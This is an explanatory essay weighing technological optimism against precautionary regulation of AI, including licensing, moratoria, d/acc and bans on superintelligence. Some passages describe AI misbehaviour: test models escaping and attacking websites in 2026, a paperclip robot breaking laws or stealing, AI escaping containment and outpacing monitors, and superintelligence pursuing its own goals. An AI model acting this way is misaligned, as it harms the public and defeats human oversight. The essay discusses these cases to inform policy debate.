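# Is banning or strictly regulating AI an effective safety strategy? Technological optimism and precaution compared

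## What do the two sides disagree about?

Governments have argued for decades over whether to restrict a new technology before or after someone shows that it does harm, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. Technological optimists expect that widespread access to useful AI will give society better tools against the occasional dangerous system or user, and they think bans and heavy rules weaken that defence. Advocates of precaution answer that society could not recover from some AI failures, so governments have to restrict AI before the harm occurs.

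In the United States, both camps hold some power. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, described incoming members of Congress who favor strict AI rules and an administration that prefers light regulation and can veto their bills.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. It comes from environmental policy, and its versions differ considerably in what they require.

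The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. This removes one excuse for delay but does little else. A government worried about factory smoke could comply by requiring a filter on the chimney rather than closing the factory. Because the measures must be cost-effective, officials must also compare what a measure achieves with what it costs.

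The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They agreed on a statement that the proponent of an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof" (SEHN, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). For AI, this would mean that a developer has to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and can't release it if the evidence is inconclusive. The signatories also asked for an open process that examines the full range of alternatives, so even the strong version doesn't automatically require a ban.

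San Francisco wrote the precautionary principle into city law in 2003, in language close to the Rio text. But the passage that *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) quotes from the law does not include the word "cost-effective". The omission matters because Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that people who use the principle assume the restriction itself does no damage.

### Permissionless innovation

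Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is the best-known advocate of the opposite default. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that people should be free to develop and deploy new technologies without officials' prior approval, unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction, and society can deal with other problems if they arise. One of his examples is the internet, where rules prohibited commercial use until 1989. He argues that the size of the loss became visible only after the restriction ended.

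Thierer later broke the idea of permissionless innovation into five claims in a talk for the Technology Liberation Front, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017). He argued that (1) innovation matters more than anything else to long-run human well-being, (2) trial and error teaches people things they cannot learn otherwise, (3) restriction should be the last resort, (4) regulators should act on evidence of concrete harm, not worst-case hypotheticals, and (5) flexible remedies after harm occurs are nearly always better than rigid controls imposed beforehand. A person can accept the first two claims and still reject the fourth for AI, on the ground that society cannot safely wait for the worst case to happen before acting.

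Both positions are less absolute than their opponents claim. Thierer conceded in the same talk that the precautionary principle is often less rigid than its critics suggest, and he said that permissionless innovation does not mean anarchy. He also admitted that both camps are weakened by the lack of an agreed definition of technological harm.

He leaves room for precaution on AI. In an essay for the same blog, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he reserved the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He put autonomous weapons in that class but left out nearly all other AI. How much he concedes depends on how the list is read. If any single item is enough, a catastrophe with a five per cent chance qualifies, and many advocates of precaution could agree with him. If a harm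 must also be highly probable, an unprecedented catastrophe will almost never qualify, because nobody can show that it is likely enough.

### Anticipation and resilience

Both defaults rest on a distinction that the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew in 1988. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage. Resilience means coping with dangers once they have appeared, and learning from them. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, the chapter where he defines the terms, takes its examples from medicine. A government that forbids the sale of a drug is anticipating, while a biomedical industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience. In the AI debate, the meaning of "resilience" has since widened to society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, whatever the source.

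According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, anticipation works only if officials know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making matters worse. They thought this knowledge was often impossible to get. Resilience needs much less foresight, but it requires a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and capable organisations, which people can use against problems that no one predicted. This is why resilience is linked to growth, and why optimists worry that restriction reduces these resources.

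Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, use early railways to show how anticipating risks can go wrong. The authorities feared that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The two still argue against waiting to regulate, because waiting is also a decision and shapes what society becomes, much as letting pollution go unchecked would. They propose making rules early and revising them often, but admit that institutions are bad at revising rules.

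According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He held that resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act accordingly. These strict conditions cover how well people can foresee a harm, but not whether anyone would be left in a position to learn from it. That omission hardly matters for drugs and boilers, because many people survive the harms they cause. It matters for AI because the case for precaution rests largely on harms that could leave no one able to learn from them.

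### A ladder of restriction

"Regulation" covers measures that differ greatly in strictness, though people on both sides use the word as if it meant one thing. The table lists these measures from mildest to strictest and applies each to the same hypothetical product, an AI system that can find and exploit flaws in software.

| Measure | What the law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact liability | Nothing in advance; whoever causes harm pays for it | A hospital sues the developer after the system wrecks its records |
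| Transparency duties | Developers disclose specified facts | The developer must publish the system's scores on hacking tests |
| Audits | An outsider checks the developer's claims | An independent firm reruns the tests and reports the results |
| Licensing | Developers obtain permission before building or release | An agency must approve the system before anyone can buy it |
| Moratorium | Everyone stops for a time | No company may train a stronger version for six months |
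| Ban | Everyone stops for good | No company may ever build a system above a set level of hacking skill |

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread signatories wanted. Under liability, transparency duties and simple audits, a developer may go ahead unless someone makes a case against it. The Rio version of the precautionary principle is compatible with any measure in the table, if the measure is worth its cost.

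Many participants in the debate support some measures and oppose others. Thierer, in his essay on AI, prefers lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law, which apply after something has gone wrong. Dean Ball goes further in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Although he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, he thinks leaving AI alone is unlikely to work, and he wants private bodies to do much of the checking of developers' safety claims. But he opposes licensing modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency, and that industry or anti-AI groups could put political pressure on it.

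Strict proposals already exist as bills. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes an earlier call for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, for at least six months. As introduced, the bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts AI safeguards. A halt with that end condition could last a few months or decades, so the distinction between a moratorium and a ban is less clear than the table suggests. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though the bill defines it more broadly), a pause on advanced development until a new federal regulator is running, and model reviews after that.

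Laws also differ in whether they regulate AI models or the industries that use them. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A strict rule for hospitals that use AI can coexist with a mild one for the companies that train it.

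### Four kinds of harm

An argument about AI safety can be right for one kind of harm and wrong for another, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

Accidents happen when a system does its job badly without anyone intending harm. For example, a program that reads medical scans misses a tumour, or a car's software misjudges a junction. Liability after the fact and learning by trial and error look strongest for accidents, because each failure is limited, victims can usually tell that they were harmed and by which company, and engineers can fix the fault.

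Misuse means deliberately using AI to do damage. Ball's example is Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic declined to release generally in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Liability is less effective against misuse because the criminal may be anonymous or abroad, and if he used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer cannot withdraw his access. But the same hacking ability lets defenders find and repair flaws first, so restricting it could help or harm security.

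Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. The extreme case, which Sanders and Casar included in their definition of superintelligence, is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Compensation and most lessons would be useless after such an event. Milder cases, which overlap with accidents, have already happened. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies that led, in the summer of 2026, to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models, so a licence required only for release would have come too late, but a rule on how companies run their tests might have helped.

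Resilience depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, and they may not notice gradual social damage because no single event causes it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser point out that AI increasingly shapes human decisions of every sort and that nobody knows the long-term effect. If people slowly lose the habit of judging for themselves, there is no crash to investigate and no plaintiff with a clear claim. Pre-release tests would probably miss the damage too, since it appears only after years of wide use.

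### When is a rule too strict?

Everyone opposes "over-regulation", so the word is useless without a test. Wildavsky and Wildavsky ask of any health rule whether its health gains outweigh the harm it does to health, and the same question works for AI rules. Let *A* be the expected harm from AI without the rule, *B* the expected harm from AI with it, and *C* the harm that the rule itself causes. The rule makes people safer if the harm it prevents, *A* − *B*, is greater than *C*. If *C* is greater, the rule is over-regulation.

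Suppose, hypothetically, that a licensing law delays an AI system that reads medical scans by a year. The review catches faults that would have killed 100 patients, but 300 others die during the delay from tumours the system would have found, so the law raises total deaths by 200. If the two numbers were reversed, the law would save 200 lives. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because its users examine the harm an activity might do but overlook the harm of preventing it.

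*C* includes the harms a rule may cause as well as the benefits it delays. A rule may slow down defensive tools, or push developers into countries with weaker safeguards. It may also make people poorer, and poverty shortens lives. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Such figures probably overstate the effect of income, since good health also makes it easier to earn, but it is plausible that higher income reduces risk.

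The test applies to each tightening of a rule as well as to the rule as a whole. Removing the worst hazards may be cheap, but removing the last traces can cost a great deal and bring very little benefit. Wildavsky and Wildavsky give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which set a threshold for factory discharges of one extra death per million people over a lifetime of exposure, roughly the chance that any of us will die in the next hour.

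For ordinary accidents, researchers can roughly estimate *A*, *B* and *C*. For catastrophes, the result can depend on tiny differences in probability. For example, a rule might cause 300 deaths a year but remove a small yearly chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people. If that chance is one in a million, the rule saves 8,000 lives a year on average and is clearly worth having. If it is one in a hundred million, the rule saves 80 and fails the test. No one can measure the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. Two people who accept the same test and the same value of human life can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ban, and much of the disagreement between optimists and advocates of precaution is of this kind.

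The dispute is about which measures reduce total harm, and for which kinds of AI harm, after counting the harm the restrictions themselves cause. A law that reduces total harm can still cost too much money or limit freedom too much, and a voter may reject it for that reason, but those objections are separate from the dispute about safety.

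## Why might building more AI make society safer?

The optimists' case against restricting AI takes several forms, but the core of the argument runs as follows:

1. Most AI systems work roughly as intended, and most of their users mean no harm.
2. The tools that these users build and run help society detect threats, repair weaknesses and respond to emergencies.
3. Outliers (rare AI systems, users or events whose harm is far above the ordinary) are few, and each of them faces many defenders.
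4. Restrictions mostly burden the benign majority, since criminals ignore licences and hostile states build their own systems.
5. Building useful AI widely therefore lowers total harm, and restricting it raises total harm.

Whether restricting AI makes people safer depends largely on whom the restriction stops. Suppose 1,000 criminals each use an AI system to launch one attack on a hospital, while the hospitals use the same system to repair their software and block 90 per cent of the attacks, so that 100 succeed. A licensing law then keeps the system from half of the criminals, who give up. But many small hospitals can't get a licence either, and the share of attacks that hospitals block falls to 60 per cent. Now 200 of the 500 remaining attacks succeed, so the law has doubled the harm. If it had stopped 900 criminals, only 40 attacks would have succeeded. The law here has to stop three-quarters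 of the criminals to avoid increasing the harm, which is quite feasible if it restricts equipment that only a few factories make but may be impossible if it restricts software that anyone can copy.

### AI as a normal technology

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without drastic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they don't think the effects will be small, but they expect AI to spread slowly into important work. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still not shown up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how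 people worked in them. Concern for safety slows adoption further. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't build a model that is impossible to abuse, because whether a task is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, at the points an attack would target. For example, spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training protect against fraudulent email, and checks on people who order dangerous materials protect against biological weapons. They would rely on much the same defences against a misaligned system, meaning one that acts against the intent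 of its developer or user.

They also expect AI to improve these defences. For example, Google has added language models to its fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find faults for defenders to fix. If developers made their models useless for this work, defenders would lose the tool, but determined attackers could still train their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities in few hands by restricting development, release or access. They doubt that governments could enforce it, and they think it would be dangerous even if it worked. With only a few models on the market, thousands of applications would share the same weaknesses, as Microsoft Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping a model secret would also be unprepared if someone stole it.

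The two authors support some regulation, including transparency duties, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they think the threat of losing a licence made self-driving car companies more careful. Most of the resilience policies they recommend would help however AI develops. But they admit that some, including open model releases and more competition between developers, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and change course if AI developed differently than they expect. Changing course would be difficult for open-weight models, because no government can recall them after release.

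### When is a government measure extraordinary?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of this view but rejected the safety half. He thought governments might need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous products off the market, because even developers can't predict what their systems will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a measure extraordinary to the degree that it (1) restricts activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, (2) limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and (3) bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. In their view, a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

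An act of Congress that banned open-weight models would have the first two marks, and an emergency order imposing the same ban would have all three. Voluntary tests before release rank low on the scale and, according to the paper, could give defenders time to prepare. But the paper's definition tilts the debate, because it makes every precautionary measure at least somewhat extraordinary. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever proposes one, just as it does under Thierer's permissionless innovation.

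Their best evidence comes from computer security. They say that fuzzers and similar tools, which anyone could download, have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. Defenders still had the advantage, because they had better access to the systems under test and because organisations working on defence paid for most of the tools. Governments never had to restrict the tools. The authors acknowledge that earlier changes were more disruptive. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could take down major websites, and the authors expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk too.

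Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent for AI systems that can act on what they find. A fuzzer reports that a program crashed, and a skilled person usually has to work out how to turn the crash into a break-in. An AI system that does both jobs removes the need for that skill, which used to limit the number of attackers. Only field data can show how much this changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

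The essay also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The authors see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could make restrictions ineffective. They conclude that governments should prioritize resilience, since restrictions can only delay access by a few months. But someone could accept their estimate and still want the restrictions, because a few months may be enough for a hospital to repair its software.

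### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, is also a technological optimist, but he doesn't think AI is a normal technology. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) describes it as a new type of mind that could overtake humans and might leave no survivors if it turned against them. He wrote the essay after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in favour of faster technological progress through markets. Buterin agreed that delay does great harm, but he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right direction. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it.

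Buterin named his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that shift the offence-defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) towards defence, without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin sees these two aims as connected. Switzerland could manage with a weak central government partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a powerful protector, who may then stay in power indefinitely.

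In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus and enough people mask or stay at home when warned. An epidemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. If a virus starts at 2.5 and clean air halves that to 1.25, people's behaviour has to cut the remaining transmission by only a little over a fifth to end the outbreak. Neither step would be enough alone. These defences work equally well whether the virus comes from a farm, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI system, and nobody has to identify the terrorist first.

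Buterin acknowledges that the idea resembles an older academic one, differential technology development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set it out in a 2022 paper, proposing that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones or at least alongside them. Protective technologies can make a risky technology safer, guard against its harms, or replace it. For research on dangerous viruses, examples would be, respectively, better laboratory containment, vaccines, and methods that use harmless viruses. The principle can justify delaying a risky technology as well as hastening a protective one, so it doesn't support faster progress in general.

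Both ideas require sorting technologies into defensive and offensive ones, but many, such as AI systems that find software flaws, are both. Buterin accepts that the sorting will be imperfect but thinks the principle is still useful.

Another objection, from critics in the AI safety community, was that filters, vaccines and secure computers might take half a century to build, while superintelligence could arrive within about six years. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay, and in 2025 he answered it with two proposals. He would begin by extending legal liability even to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless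 three international bodies signed off every week, and the signatures would cover all the chips or none, so no government could easily exempt its own military.

Buterin considers both proposals temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Even so, he wants an emergency brake that would be a very strict moratorium if used.

### Can good AI stop bad AI?

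Andreessen and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, have defended the simpler idea that if someone builds a dangerous AI system, people with good AI systems will be able to stop it. Their argument holds only if the good systems are stronger or more numerous, whereas Buterin wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

The argument that more AI makes society safer is most convincing where attack and defence move at the same speed. A bank's AI system can check payments as fast as a criminal's system can forge them. But some defences depend on slow physical work. If one AI system designed a new virus, a hundred equally capable systems might design a vaccine the next day, but factories would still need months to produce it. The LessWrong essay *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that a small lead in intelligence may give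 a very large lead in offensive power. If so, the first dangerous system to pull ahead might be too powerful for any number of weaker systems to match.

### Four conditions

The optimists' conclusion follows only if four conditions hold.

**Harm must be bounded.** Buterin writes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, such as London's deadly smog of 1952. This can happen only if the problem leaves people alive to fix it, as the smog did.

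**Defenders must get the tools in time.** Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, count slow adoption as a safeguard because cautious institutions won't hand important decisions to untested AI. But hospitals and power companies are cautious too, so they will be just as slow to adopt AI for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker doesn't have to go through this slow process to cause harm.

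**Several layers of protection are of little use if one cause can defeat them all.** That cause may lie outside the layers themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly soon after the storm but flights remained delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Shared weaknesses can also arise in a free market, without any government restrictions. If every bank bought its fraud detection from whichever company had the best model, one flaw in that model would expose them all.

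**Someone must pay for defence.** Companies sell AI to customers who want to write faster or hire fewer people. A small town's water plant may need protection far more than these customers do but have no money for it.

### Does AI resemble earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on precedents such as electricity, but many critics deny that AI is comparable. These critics argue that earlier inventions gave people better tools for thinking or working, whereas AI might take over the thinking. Buterin compares AI's arrival to the moment when humans surpassed monkeys.

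The two authors answer that the danger comes from power rather than intelligence, and that organisations give a system power in stages, trusting it with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

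The cyberattacks of summer 2026 that MacCarthy and Beier described are evidence against this answer, because the AI systems reached important targets before anyone had promoted them. But society absorbed the attacks, as an optimist would predict.

Recent evidence also casts some doubt on one of the authors' own forecasts, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. People often enjoy giving to charity, so this is not a clean test of the forecast, but it makes it harder to believe that trained humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

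Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe the median outcome, but the case for precaution concerns the worst few per cent of outcomes. A forecast can be right about the median and still be almost no guide to those. They respond that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This sensible rule favours better backups and disease surveillance. It gives much less support to open releases of the most capable models, which could do harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, if their view of superintelligence is wrong.

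### Losing control without an outlier

The optimists' argument assumes that serious harm comes from a few bad systems or users. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their societies without any such system or user. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour, that need shrinks. A government that draws most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can use their wealth to influence the government. Each step might be legal and profitable, and every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner wants.

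Buterin described part of this process in 2023. He argued that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and that replacing them with robots would remove this check on a dictator. He also argued that competition would favour societies that let machines make decisions, because keeping humans in charge would slow the others down.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust matter far more than the catastrophes that others fear, though they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also expect humans to stay in control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. But this argument covers only the control of owners, who could control their AI perfectly and still no longer need other people.

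More defensive AI wouldn't solve this problem, because there is no attacker to defend against. Licensing individual models wouldn't either, since every model could pass its safety review. Buterin proposes building AI as a tool that extends what people can do, and avoiding highly autonomous agents. Governments would probably have to encourage that choice, because a business that wants to save on wages has good reason to prefer the agents.

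### Who would build the defences?

Resilience also needs a competent government, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the United States has one. Officials would have to pass laws, fund defences, coordinate many agencies and warn thousands of organisations about new threats. According to the Knight Institute essay, decades of veto points and procedure have left the federal government bad at this. Even where optimists and their opponents agree, as on transparency and audits, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action. Restricting a handful of companies is easier, and a president can do it alone.

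This weakens the comparison that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on. If resilience is better than restriction only when a government carries it out well, a government that can't might be safer with a clumsy restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair the normal process of government, which the country will need for later technologies too. They can also point out that restriction takes a lot of effort. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

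In the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence for most of the measures meant to make society resilient to AI-related harm. They sort these measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. For cyberattacks, these could be, in order, stronger logins, networks that cut off infected machines, offline backups, and incident reports that help others prepare. The report judges current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is still at an early stage.

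The report gives some support to the claim that AI helps defenders, at least in computer security. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Optimism may be less justified about pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in biology too, through better screening for dangerous genetic sequences, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

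Defences are also short of money, because whoever pays for one receives only a small part of the benefit. A company that screens DNA orders protects the whole world but can charge only its own customers. Buterin wants new forms of public funding because open-source defensive technology often has no business model. Bengio and colleagues list a £4 million grant programme from the UK AI Security Institute and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that money is for several causes, and technical work on AI resilience is only one of them. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

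## Why might precaution be the safer rule?

More money for defences would help against survivable harms, but advocates of precaution argue that the usual way of weighing risks against benefits does not work when people might not survive.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues take the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). Ruin is a loss that makes recovery impossible. For example, a gambler who loses his whole fortune can't win it back because he has nothing left to bet.

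Suppose a gambler stakes everything he owns in every round of a game, with a 99 per cent chance of increasing his fortune by 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. After 50 rounds, a large crowd of such gamblers would together own almost seven times what they started with, but about 39.5 per cent of them would be bankrupt. The average is high despite these losses because each survivor has more than eleven times his original fortune. A civilisation is in the position of a single gambler, with no crowd of survivors to make up for its loss.

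The same arithmetic applies to a society that runs a 1 per cent chance each year of an event it can't recover from. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 60.5 per cent, so its chance of ruin is 39.5 per cent. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. Later benefits can't offset this, because a cure for cancer in year 51 can't help a society that ended in year 30. Taleb and colleagues add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any finite benefit. They want policymakers to treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

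They apply this rule only to harms that can spread through a whole system, and where one event can be worse than all the others combined. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for small amounts of nuclear power, because a reactor accident stays local. Ordinary risk management would also be enough for an AI system that misreads scans in one hospital, but not for one that could copy itself across the world's computers and that nobody could switch off.

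The mathematics is sound, but it supports less than Taleb and colleagues conclude. Ruin becomes certain only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and then halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent danger than against a brief one.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss also counts against slowing AI down, which carries some chance of ruin because better AI might have stopped an engineered pandemic. If every option has an infinite expected loss, the sensible choice is the one with the lowest probability of ruin. But finding that option requires comparing probabilities, which Taleb and colleagues hoped to avoid.

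### The vulnerable world

We can't tell from the ruin argument which technologies could cause ruin. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

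In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Secrecy would have failed, since other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people there would probably be hundreds who did.

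According to Bostrom's hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
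3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

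Partial restrictions achieve little against a technology like the easy bomb. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some technologies would need just one such person. By contrast, stopping most of the criminals who attack hospitals prevents most of the harm from those attacks.

A technology can also be a black ball when only a few powerful actors have it and none of them wants destruction. Bostrom's example is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. In other cases, such as carbon emissions, millions of slightly harmful choices add up. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would fit this pattern.

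Each of these dangers would require different evidence. For misuse, researchers would have to find that AI lets untrained people carry out attacks that used to require experts, that defenders can't contain the damage, and that the necessary equipment is too common to control. The danger depends on how destructive an attack is as well as how easy it is. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort produced a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release.

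If developers went ahead with systems they considered unsafe because they expected their rivals to do so, that would be evidence of a dangerous race. There are already signs of this pressure. Hunt (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

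The loss-of-control hypothesis would be supported if AI systems escaped containment and became harder to stop as their abilities grew. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 were a mild early case. If developers caught each new escape faster than the last, the hypothesis would look less likely. But success with weaker systems might not carry over to a system much more capable than the people monitoring it.

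### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Critics of d/acc doubt that any number of weaker AI systems could stop a much stronger one, just as a hundred club chess players voting on each move would lose to a top chess program. Advocates of prohibition think a superintelligence would outmatch every army, police force and weaker AI system in the same way. They therefore doubt that society could catch it and repair the damage the way it can with other outliers.

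Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known version of this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The claim is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase that Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes from the book.

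In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could learn through trial and error to make AI pursue human goals, much as the pioneers of flight learned from their crashes. But humanity might not survive its first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares even want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, but not before people know how to do it safely.

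Current techniques produce AI systems that are largely opaque even to their engineers, who train them on enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Miotti also points out that a human decides whether to kill with a nuclear weapon, while a superintelligence could pursue its own objectives. Even if one company found a way to control a superintelligence, a rival could still build one without using that solution.

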